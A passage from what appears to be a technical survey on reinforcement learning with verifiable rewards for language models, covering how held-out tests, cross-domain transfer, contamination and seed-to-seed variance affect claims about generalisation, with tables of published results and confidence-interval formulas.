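| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 35.4 → 41.9 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

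Ye and colleagues infer that the other components preserve abilities outside mathematics. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary instruction-trained model of the same size, scored 78.3 per cent on SafetyBench, about the same as Qwen2.5-7B-R1 before extraction, so a model can do well on this test without those components. The harm may instead come from the extraction, which scales one component up to the size of the whole update.

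The Llama model accounts for three of the four gains. Unlike the other four models, it had also gone through supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, both before and after reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues suggest that this fine-tuning had made the model forget some of what it knew, and that discarding most of the update restored some of that knowledge.

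## Which held-out tests reveal weak transfer

Tests of held-out accuracy vary widely in strength, depending on how much the test problems differ from the training problems. The method that kept only the rank-1 component looked almost as good as ordinary training on held-out puzzles, but clearly worse on a safety test. A developer who had run only the puzzle test would have missed the loss.

| Test | Failure it can detect | Failure it can miss |
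|---|---|---|
| New problems from the same source | Memorised answers | A habit that works throughout the source and nowhere else |
| Reworded problems | Dependence on a particular prompt or answer format | A method that fails on other problems |
| Harder or easier problems | A method that works only at the training difficulty | Losses in other subjects |
| New domains | Narrow gains and lost abilities | Losses in domains that nobody tested |

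The tests are ordered by their distance from the training distribution, but a model that passes a later test may still fail an earlier one. For example, a model trained on mathematics could get better at code and still depend on the exact wording of its instructions. Each test also needs the starting model's score as a baseline.

### New problems from the same source

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, argue that new problems from a familiar source no longer reveal much about reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training split and another, the "oracle", directly on its test split, then scored both on the test split. With $P$ for accuracy on that split, their Oracle Performance Gap is

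$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}}$$

Unlike the generalisation gap, this measure compares two models on the same problems, so a difference in difficulty between the splits cannot distort it.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO. DeepScaler contains competition mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains questions from Spanish medical exams.

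| Benchmark | Starting model | Trained on 10% of training split | Trained on all of it | Oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 73.64 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 88.76 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.05 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 72.94 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% |

Training on the test questions gave almost no advantage. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good score on unseen problems is no longer enough to show generalisation. Their argument holds if the two splits share the same quirks. For example, if every answer in both is a small whole number, a habit of guessing small whole numbers raises the score equally on each, leaving no gap between them even though the habit is useless elsewhere.

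A gap near zero could also mean that the model generalised within the source, or that training was too light for the oracle to memorise anything. Training lasted five passes, whereas the models that fitted eight problems had seen each one hundreds of times. The oracle version of the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model scored only 64.6 per cent on the MATH questions it had trained on, 2.4 points above its starting score. On three of the four benchmarks in the table, a tenth of the training split produced at least 90 per cent of the gain, so most of what the model learned did not depend on which problems it saw.

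Supervised fine-tuning gave much larger gaps, from 4.7 to 36 per cent, which the team treats as the normal pattern. That contrast is weak because fine-tuning had mostly made the models worse. The fine-tuned oracle beat the starting model in only one of eight comparisons, and its two HeadQA scores match the starting model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

Pang and Wang's first digit-string model is a clearer example of what this kind of test misses. It did well on new functions of the familiar kind but failed on functions that change the string's length.

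### The same questions in different words

A rewording test keeps the problem and its answer but changes the surrounding instructions. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, ran such tests on models that answer questions about images, including exam diagrams, medical scans and scanned documents. They trained with one prompt template and tested with up to 15 others that had the same meaning. The table averages accuracy over seven tests, each run with three seeds.

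| Training method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training prompt | Reworded | Qwen3-VL-8B, training prompt | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.9% | 49.9% | 55.4% | 55.8% |
| GRPO | 52.2% | 49.2% | 57.5% | 56.3% |
| GRPO with five templates | 51.5% | 50.4% | 57.0% | 56.1% |
| PIRL | 52.8% | 52.7% | 58.4% | 57.8% |

Rewording lowered the older model's score after GRPO by about 3 points, more than it had gained from training. The newer model's score fell by just over a point, so more than a third of its gain over the starting model's original score remained.

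PIRL, the team's own method, lost less than a point on average, although it lost 2.7 points on one medical test with each model. It trains on five templates and gives a right answer a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0 and an unreadable one −1, so the reward separates errors of content from errors of format. An adversarial step shifts the numerical representation of the instructions in whatever direction lowers the reward, and a consistency penalty discourages the model from changing its answer in response. The adversarial step may be unnecessary, because the templates and the new reward removed the average loss on the exam questions without it.

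Tang and colleagues also prove that training reward cannot reveal this weakness. Two policies that behave identically on every training template earn the same training reward, whatever they do on other templates. If a share $m$ of test prompts uses an unseen template and rewards span a range $\Delta$, their test rewards can differ by up to $m\Delta$, which is 0.2 when rewards run from 0 to 1 and a fifth of the prompts use a new template.

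A rewording test is valid only if the new wording leaves the task unchanged. A second test in the study altered the inputs more heavily, turning multiple-choice questions into open ones. Accuracy on MathVista, which combines mathematics with images, fell by 47 to 49 points for every model, including the starting models, which had not had reinforcement learning. Without the starting models' scores, the fall would have looked like damage from reinforcement learning.

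In a related test, Chen and colleagues replaced a mathematical rule with an invented one. One problem calculated the number of divisors of 12 with a sum instead of the product used in the real rule. Their trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8 per cent on ordinary problems and 41.2 per cent on altered ones, often because it applied the real rule anyway. A human check of 50 altered problems found about 5 per cent unsolvable, far too few to explain the gap. But the study lacks a comparison with the starting model, which may have applied the real rules just as often, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning caused the failure.

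### Harder, easier and less similar problems

An average over problems of mixed difficulty can hide a failure on the hardest ones. Chen and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels of difficulty, then trained a separate copy of each model on each level. The five copies of the 7-billion-parameter model averaged between 78.6 and 80.1 per cent over all levels of the training problems. On Level 5, the hardest, the copy trained on Level 1 scored 52.0 per cent, compared with 64.0 per cent for the copy trained on Level 5.

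However, the first copy had trained on those same problems. On new Level 5 problems it scored 52.5 per cent, while the Level 1 copy and the starting model both scored 50.0. Scores on the new problems move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems per level, so the first copy led by only one problem.

The results for the 3-billion-parameter model are stronger evidence that hard training problems help. On new Level 5 problems, it scored 22.5 per cent before training, 32.5 after training on Level 1 and 47.5 after training on Level 5. Training on Level 1 therefore raised the score by 10 points, although the team describes the result as the collapse of shallow heuristics. Each trained score comes from the checkpoint that did best on this same test, which inflates it.

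The team then varied similarity instead of difficulty. From a pool of about 45,000 problems, they trained on 2,000 with closely related text and tested on five groups of 80 other problems, each group less similar to the training problems than the one before. They measured similarity with a program that turns text into vectors. The table shows the change in accuracy from the starting model, in percentage points.

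| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The steady decline in both models is better evidence than the losses at the far end, which are two or three problems out of 80. The cause is uncertain because text that differs in topic may also differ in difficulty.

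Training on harder problems can improve results within a domain and worsen them outside it. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the Qwen2.5-7B base model, each trained for 200 steps on mathematics, one on the full range of problems and the other on mainly hard ones. The hard set raised the best score on AIME 2024 from 15.8 to 21.7 per cent, a gain of less than two of the test's 30 problems. It also lowered the best score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, from 82.3 to 73.1 per cent, a loss of about 15 tasks. A developer who tested only mathematics would have chosen the hard set and missed this loss. Results did not fall on every test outside mathematics, since accuracy on a harder test of reading tables rose by 3.5 points.

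### Training on one domain and testing on others

*Breaking Barriers* compares training reward with transfer most directly. It trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO: one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive subjects such as medicine and law. Each copy made one pass through 40,000 problems. The table gives the rise in training reward and the change in accuracy from the starting model, in points. The accuracy changes are simple averages over four mathematics, seven code and five knowledge benchmarks.

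| Trained on | Rise in training reward | Mathematics tests | Code tests | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9.7% | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Code | 21.7% | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge | 71.0% | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

The run with the largest rise in reward did worst on tests of its own broad subject, and the run with the smallest rise transferred best. These rises cannot rank the runs, because the rewards come from different problems and a low starting reward makes the percentage rise larger. But the table does show that the size of a rise is a poor guide to transfer.

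FinBench, a test of financial problems, accounts for most of the knowledge losses. Without it, the changes in the last column are 0.0, +0.2 and −0.8. In the paper's own averages, which weight each benchmark by its number of problems and repetitions, the knowledge run also falls significantly on knowledge tests. But the conclusion that mathematics and code training harm knowledge tasks in general depends heavily on FinBench.

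In a longer mathematics run, the gap between accuracy on mathematics and on everything else widened over time. After 100 steps, accuracy was 1.7 points above the starting model on mathematics and 0.3 points below it on everything else. After 1,200 steps, or about two passes through the training problems, it was 4.7 points above on mathematics and 1.5 points below on everything else. This matches the definition of over-optimisation on the training distribution, although the drop outside mathematics is small. More than half of that drop had appeared by step 600, before the first pass ended, so repeated problems cannot be the main cause.

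The paper also compares 18 published models with the models they were trained from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains they had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere, but results varied greatly between models. Twelve did worse outside their training domains, but eight did worse inside them too. The models also differ in algorithm, data and starting point, as well as domain.

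The paper reports a 2.7-point advantage for an equal mixture of the three domains, but the differences in its table average only 0.09 points. The table compares the mixed run with the worst single-domain run in each domain, and the differences are +1.81 points for knowledge, +1.93 for code and −3.47 for mathematics. The loss in mathematics is also doubtful, because the scoring may have changed between evaluations: two mathematics runs of apparently the same length scored 87.1 and 72.6 per cent on MATH-500. The comparison therefore does not show whether mixing helps or harms performance.

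### Results that show wider transfer

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found far less harm. The study first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples of mathematics, science, code, chat and tool use, then trained five copies with GRPO, one on each domain. The table shows percentage accuracy on one benchmark from each domain. BFCL tests whether a model calls external programs correctly.

| Trained on | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | BFCL v3 |
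|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 56.0 | 55.9 | 42.7 | 79.5 | 50.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.7 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 80.6 | 50.3 |
| Code | 61.6 | 65.0 | 46.6 | 78.7 | 50.6 |
| Science | 64.7 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 78.9 | 49.6 |
| Instruction following | 67.8 | 60.8 | 49.6 | 90.9 | 50.6 |
| Tool use | 57.6 | 63.0 | 46.1 | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| All five | 81.2 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 93.5 | 60.7 |

Across the study's nine benchmarks, a copy of the model was tested outside the domain it was trained on in 36 cases. Accuracy rose in 33 of them, and the largest fall was 0.7 points. This is strong evidence that training on one domain does not generally lower accuracy in others.

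The broad fine-tuning before reinforcement learning may explain much of the difference from *Breaking Barriers*, since it covered every test domain. Some of the gains may also come from a generic skill, such as finishing long answers properly. Practice at following instructions raised AIME accuracy by almost 12 points, and it is hard to see what else it would teach that could do this.

The nine benchmarks did not reveal a decline in the models' ability to judge their own answers. When each model judged its answers after reading its own reasoning, the average score fell from 83.3 after fine-tuning to 58.1 after training on all five domains. On IFEval it fell from 72.3 to 27.5. If the score is the percentage of correct verdicts, a model that approved everything would have scored about 93, because about 93% of its answers were correct. Each model judged different answers, so the scores are not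 strictly comparable, but a fall this large probably reflects a real change.

Cheng and colleagues found that transfer depended on the domain being tested. They built a dataset called Guru and trained on 3,000 problems from each of six domains, separately and together. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what a program does) improved mainly with training on problems from the same domain. The team suggests this is because the starting model's initial training included much more material from the first three domains.

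The combined run matched or beat the single-domain runs, as mixing domains also did in Olmo 3. But it trained on six times as many problems as any of them. The team also chose every checkpoint by its average score over all the test tasks, which puts single-domain runs at a disadvantage in their own domains.

Guru-7B, a larger run on the full dataset, shows how much of an apparent gain in general ability can come from training on the kinds of task being tested. It scored 39.4 out of 100 on logic-grid puzzles, a type of puzzle it had trained on, with partial credit for partly correct solutions. Three comparable models trained mainly on mathematics and science scored 1 or less. On IFEval and LiveBench, which lay outside its six training domains, Guru-7B scored 35.8 and 18.6 per cent, while General-Reasoner, one of those three models, scored 39.6 and 19.8 per cent. The 32-billion-parameter version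 of Guru led its rivals on both tests, though by only 0.2 points on IFEval.

Other studies report positive transfer. In *VBVR-Pro* (2026), a visual reasoning model's scores inside and outside its training domains rose together during RLVR, and the outside score ended at 0.377, compared with 0.328 after supervised fine-tuning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports improvement in every branch of mathematics it covered, and on outside mathematics benchmarks over four seeds. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates statistical guarantees of accuracy for 12 cases in which a model was trained on one domain and tested on another. Nine of the 12 improved on the starting model. Training on mathematics improved results in every other domain, while training on database queries made results in mathematics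 worse.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, varying the prompts and the source of the reward separately. The reward came from either a verifier that checked final answers or a reward model that scored whole responses. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test open-ended answers, with another language model as judge.

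| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Chat training produced 93 per cent of the MATH-500 gain from mathematics training, but only 61 per cent of the AIME gain. Mathematics training with a verifier produced 45 per cent of the AlpacaEval gain from chat training. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the same mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, so most of the difference between mathematics and chat training came from the prompts. The same replacement added 12.7 points when the prompts were broader questions from the web.

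The result held on an 8-billion-parameter model. With a different judge, the runs ranked in the same order, but the size of the difference changed. The result does not measure transfer alone, because a reward model that predicts human preferences is similar to a judge that compares chat answers, which makes AlpacaEval nearly an in-distribution test for the chat run. The chat prompts also covered many subjects, while the mathematics prompts covered one. Mathematics training improved open-ended answers a great deal, but a developer who looked only at mathematics and code would have judged the runs nearly equal.

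### Contamination

All these tests assume that the model has not already seen the answers. Contamination occurs when test problems, or close copies of them, appear in the training data. They can be in the reinforcement learning set or in the much larger body of text used in initial training. In the first case, held-out accuracy partly measures memorised training answers.

Contamination from pretraining can look like transfer. If a model has partly memorised the answers to a mathematics test, training it on another domain may make its recall more reliable, and the higher score would then look like better general reasoning. Chen and colleagues argue that contamination does not explain their small gaps, because the trained models clearly beat the models they started from, but better recall would also produce that improvement. Their similar results on Llama-3-8B are more reassuring, because the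 best evidence of contamination concerns Qwen2.5.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* recommends testing several model families on problems that cannot have leaked into their training data. Its generator, RandomCalculation, produces new arithmetic problems of any length. Models cannot have memorised the answers to these problems, but long calculations test only a narrow kind of reasoning.

Removing duplicates from the training data is a partial remedy. Cheng and colleagues dropped any question whose text appeared in full inside another, which removed 27.2 per cent of their mathematics problems. They chose this strict rule because looser measures of similarity flagged distinct problems that shared a template. But it would miss a test problem that differs from a training problem only in its names or numbers.

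### How far apart two domains are

"Out-of-domain" can mean a different exam in the same subject or a different kind of task altogether, so the label alone does not say how demanding a test is. *Breaking Barriers* tried to put a number on the distance. Its authors had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 test problems and GPT-4o label each step of the reasoning, for example as planning, carrying out a calculation or checking. With $p_i$ and $q_i$ for the shares of step type $i$ in two domains, the Jeffreys divergence is

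$$J(P,Q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This measure is zero when the shares are identical. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge tasks. Benchmarks within a single domain differed by 0.14 to 0.19 on average, so by this measure code is hardly farther from mathematics than one knowledge test is from another.

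The measure is limited as a predictor of transfer because it gives the same distance in both directions, whereas in the same paper training on mathematics helped code but not the reverse. It also ignores subject knowledge, and it describes how Claude reasons, which may differ from how the trained model reasons.

Reports should accompany any number with a written description of whether the test differs from training in source, wording, difficulty, subject, answer format or type of reward, and whether earlier fine-tuning covered the test domain. Readers can check a claim that "mathematics training improved code by 1.8 points in a model already fine-tuned on code" and compare it with other results, unlike the vaguer claim that it "generalised out of domain".

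## How much of a difference is chance

Many of the differences between held-out scores above are only one to three points, and often each score comes from a single training run. Repeating a run or a test alone can change a score by that much. Researchers use "variance" for at least four different things, and an error bar computed for one can be much too narrow for another.

### Four kinds of variation

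| What varies | Why it varies | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards within a group | The model answers the same problem differently on each try | Training, as the model comes to solve every try |
| Average reward from step to step | Each batch has different problems and answers | Larger batches, or smoothing the curve |
| Test score of a finished model | The test has few questions, and the model's answers vary | More questions and, up to a point, more answers per question |
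| Ability of the finished model from run to run | The seed changes the order of problems and the answers that the model learns from | Averaging over more runs |

GRPO learns from the variation within a group. The other three kinds make runs harder to compare.

How smooth a reward curve looks depends largely on the batch size. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that when average accuracy on test questions is $p$, about half of the total variance $p(1-p)$ comes from differences in difficulty between questions and half from variation in the model's answers to the same question. If training problems follow the same pattern, with eight answers each and an average accuracy of 50 per cent, the standard error of the average reward is 4.7 points for a batch of 64 problems and 1.7 points for a batch of 512. Averaging the curve over 20 steps reduces the error for the 64-problem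 batch to about 1 point without changing the model.

A smooth curve therefore doesn't show that a test score is precise, or that another run would end in the same place. It comes from a single run with one seed. A curve of test accuracy also uses the same questions at every step, so it doesn't show how much the score depends on which questions were chosen. In an example from Wang, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. If both models give the same answers every time, their curves are flat, but each score still has a standard error of 5 points from the choice of questions.

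### The error on a small test

If a model answers each of $n$ questions once and gets a share $p$ right, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the standard error of a test score by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. On a test of 30 problems, such as AIME, a score of 30 per cent has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/30}$, or about 8.4 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 14 to 46 per cent.

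Sampling $K$ answers per question reduces only part of this error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)}$$

Here $x$ is the model's true success rate on a question, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its answers to that question. If the two parts are equal, as in Wang's pattern, the standard error on 30 problems at 30 per cent accuracy falls as follows:

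| Answers per question | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 6.1 |
| 64 | 6.0 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 |

The remaining 5.9 points of standard error come from the choice of problems, so more answers would not lower them. Even with unlimited answers, reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 1,050 problems.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the part of the chance variation in scores that sampling more answers can reduce. They tested nine models 20 times each with different evaluation seeds, which change the sampled answers but not the model. They reported a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because the standard deviation for independent answers on a 30-question test such as AIME 2024 is at most 9.1 points,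 and the largest in their main AIME 2024 results is 8.9. They recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for small tests.

One of the starting models, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7 per cent on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten seeds. The formula for a single answer per question gives a standard deviation of 8.3 points. The measured deviation is lower because all ten runs used the same 30 problems. Averaging the runs leaves an error of about 1.5 points on those problems, but still about 7 points for AIME-style problems in general.

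When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models built on that starting model, only DeepScaleR, among those trained with reinforcement learning, had improved significantly across the tests. They also report signs of overfitting. Two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.0 and 7.3 points on AIME 2024, but changed by only −0.9 and +0.1 on AIME 2025. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but so could chance on two 30-problem tests, or the difficulty of AIME 2025, on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.7 per cent. The retest also covered only one trained model per method, and repeating the tests on that model cannot show whether a second training run would give the same result.

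Even the computer matters. The same model's score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

Subtracting two models' scores question by question on the same test removes most of the error that comes from the choice of questions, because hard questions tend to be hard for both models. On HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50 per cent must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if each score has its own error bar. Pairing the questions and averaging several answers to each one reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

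### Differences between training runs

Even a perfect test measures only the model that one training run happened to produce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly ($p = 0.0016$). *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) is a guide to how many seeds such comparisons need.

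Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar problem while teaching language models to reason in Greek. They trained a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, and tested each version on the same questions without random sampling. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

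The paper describes the variation from training as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points for a test of that size. If ±3.4 is a 95 per cent margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds is about 2.5 times as large. Three runs give only a rough estimate, and the paper's 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. In the weak run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41 per cent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 per cent in the others, so formatting errors may explain some of the drop. The runs also used supervised fine-tuning, so the ratio may not hold for reinforcement learning.

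Estimates of chance variation in reinforcement learning differ widely. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 per cent over six mathematics tests, though their AIME 2024 scores ranged from 24.2 to 26.5. Verma's practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), based on runs with one or a few graphics processors, gives a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds.

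Changing only the seed can also miss much of the variation. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, repeatedly trained a model that operates websites, varying both the seed and the sample of training data. The seed explained at most 10 per cent of the variance in success rates. On the hardest task, the data sample explained 48 per cent, and much of the rest remained even when the seed and data were the same. Elsewhere in the study, five runs had success rates of 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 per cent at clicking a particular filter, none of them close to the average of 53 per cent. The method combined reinforcement learning with imitation of a stronger model, so the exact shares may not apply to RLVR. Even so, when developers compare mixtures, it would be prudent to draw new problems from each source for every repetition.

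### A confidence interval from paired seeds

Suppose methods A and B each train once with each of $n$ seeds, and $d_s$ is A's score minus B's for seed $s$. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average difference is

$$\bar d \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s_d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s=1}^{n}(d_s - \bar d)^2}$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ accounts for the added uncertainty of estimating the spread from few runs. It is 4.30 for three seeds and 2.20 for twelve. In this formula, $n$ is the number of pairs of runs, regardless of how many questions the test has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that 200 test questions can't substitute for 200 training seeds.

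Three seeds can be enough when the differences are consistent. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), the new method VEPO beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The average is 2.2 and $s_d$ is 0.17, so the interval is 2.2 ± 0.4. Other experiments are far noisier. In *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), which made six comparisons with three pairs of seeds, the smallest reliably detectable effect ranged from 7.8 to 36.4 points. The method in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) beat GRPO on AIME 2024 by 8.9 to 17.4 points across five seeds. The interval is 12.1 ± 4.0, so the gain is clearly above zero but could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 16 points.

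This interval treats the test questions as fixed, so it describes how results would vary with new seeds on the same test. Resampling the questions for a single pair of runs captures variation from the choice of questions but not variation between runs. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the published intervals came from resampling only the questions. With the variation between two control runs added, the smallest detectable effect was about 3 points.

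### Eleven data methods with twelve seeds each

*DataFlex-RL* applied paired intervals to methods that choose or weight training data. The team trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model for 300 steps with GRPO in 13 configurations, each with the same 12 seeds, making 156 runs in all. The training set had 15,000 problems, a third each from mathematics, logic and science. The overall score is an average of 12 tests, weighted so that the three domains count equally. Ordinary GRPO with uniform sampling raised the score from 42.01 to 49.77, a gain of 7.76 points with an interval of 7.28 to 8.25.

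Two of the 13 configurations were controls. The table compares each of the other 11 with its control, in points. The control is a fixed, equal mixture of the domains for the last three and uniform sampling for the rest.

| Method | What it does | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| difffilter | Keeps problems solved more than 20% and less than 80% of the time | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
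| maxvar | Keeps the half of each group with the most varied rewards | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
| gfpo | Keeps the three answers of five with the most reward for their length | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| topk | Keeps the half of the batch with the largest advantages, positive or negative | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
| ar | Gives improbable tokens less weight | −0.28 | −1.15 to 0.60 |
| per | Gives large advantages somewhat more weight | −0.86 | −3.28 to 1.57 |
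| softmax | Gives large advantages exponentially more weight | −0.23 | −1.44 to 0.98 |
| diffband | Doubles the weight of answers with middling rewards | −0.02 | −0.61 to 0.57 |
| reward_gap | Samples more from domains with low reward | +0.45 | −0.09 to 1.00 |
| dump_ucb | Samples more from domains with large advantages or few samples so far | +0.61 | −0.02 to 1.25 |
| tscl | Samples more from domains where reward is changing fastest | +0.16 | −0.61 to 0.93 |

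Every interval includes zero. The first three seeds alone would have been misleading, because topk led on those but fell below uniform sampling across all 12.

Both controls sample the three domains equally, but uniform sampling scored 49.77 and the fixed mixture 49.00. This 0.77-point gap is larger than any gain in the table. The spread across seeds suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 per cent of the time, so something else may have differed between the two sets of runs. All three adaptive mixtures scored higher than their own control, the fixed mixture, but lower than uniform sampling.

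Pairing runs by seed helped little here. The published intervals imply that $s_d$ was on average about 4 per cent smaller than it would have been for unrelated runs. Two runs with the same seed start alike, but once their updates differ, they also learn from different answers.

The choice of tests can also change which configuration ranks first. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the team ranked nine configurations, with three seeds each, on all 12 tests and then on only six, five in mathematics and one in science. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.33. The team attributes the negative correlation mainly to leaving out the logic tests. But with only nine configurations, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.8 to +0.4, so the rankings may be unrelated, as one would expect if most of the differences were noise.

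Failing to find a gain does not prove that the methods are equivalent. For a typical comparison in the table, $s_d$ is about 1.2 points, so 12 seeds would detect a true gain of about 1.1 points four times out of five but would usually miss a gain of half a point. The team also does not rule out gains from longer training, other settings or other kinds of method. Results may also differ between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, where GRPO gained 10.25 points, softmax scored 18.66, compared with 21.12 for uniform sampling. Every test domain was also a training domain, so the experiment does not test transfer to unseen domains.

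### How many seeds a claim about mixtures needs

A claim that one training mixture earns higher reward but transfers worse needs evidence for both differences. The difference in reward is usually easy to establish, since a mixture with easier problems can raise the average by tens of points. The number of seeds needed therefore depends on the difference in transfer.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, gives a formula that separates the sources of noise. To detect a true difference $\delta$ four times out of five, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of paired seeds is about

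$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}, \qquad V = \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed} \times \text{item}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{mK}$$

where $m$ is the number of test items and $K$ the number of attempts at each. The three variances describe how much the difference between the methods changes from seed to seed overall, from seed to seed on particular items, and from one attempt to the next. More items and attempts shrink the last two terms but leave the first unchanged, so beyond some point only more training runs help.

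$s_d^2$ from a pilot experiment can replace $V$ in the formula. The table below adds two seeds to the formula's result as a rough correction for small samples. It uses an $s_d$ of 1.2 points, which is typical for the 12-test average in *DataFlex-RL*, and an $s_d$ of 3.2 points, which comes from AIME 2024 alone in the five-seed comparison above.

| True difference in transfer | Seeds per mixture, 12-test average | Seeds per mixture, one small test |
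|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14 | 83 |
| 2 points | 5 | 23 |
| 3 points | 4 | 11 |
| 5 points | 3 | 6 |

Noisier training requires more seeds to detect the same difference. Verma calculates that if each mixture has a standard deviation of 5 points and pairing gives no benefit, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 seeds per mixture, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes about 99.

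Few of the mixture comparisons described earlier have close to enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* lists one run for each mixture, so readers can't estimate how much results vary between runs. If seeds varied as much as in Verma's runs, confirming a true difference of 2.6 points, the gap between its "balanced" and "synthetic-heavy" agents, would take nearly 60 runs per mixture. *CircuitLens*, with three or five seeds per condition, could not reliably detect gaps smaller than about two points, even if its averages were as stable as those in *DataFlex-RL*. Sahu and Pandey estimate that, with variation like theirs, a single-run improvement of the size researchers typically publish would have the wrong sign about a third of the time.

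These counts apply to two mixtures that the developer picked in advance. Someone who tests eleven independent differences at the 5 per cent level has a 43 per cent chance of at least one false finding if none of the differences is real. Picking the run with the steepest curve and the worst transfer from a large batch of experiments carries the same risk. To correct for this, the developer can retrain that run's mixture and the one it is compared with, using new seeds, and calculate the interval from the new runs alone.

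## Choosing a checkpoint and a mixture

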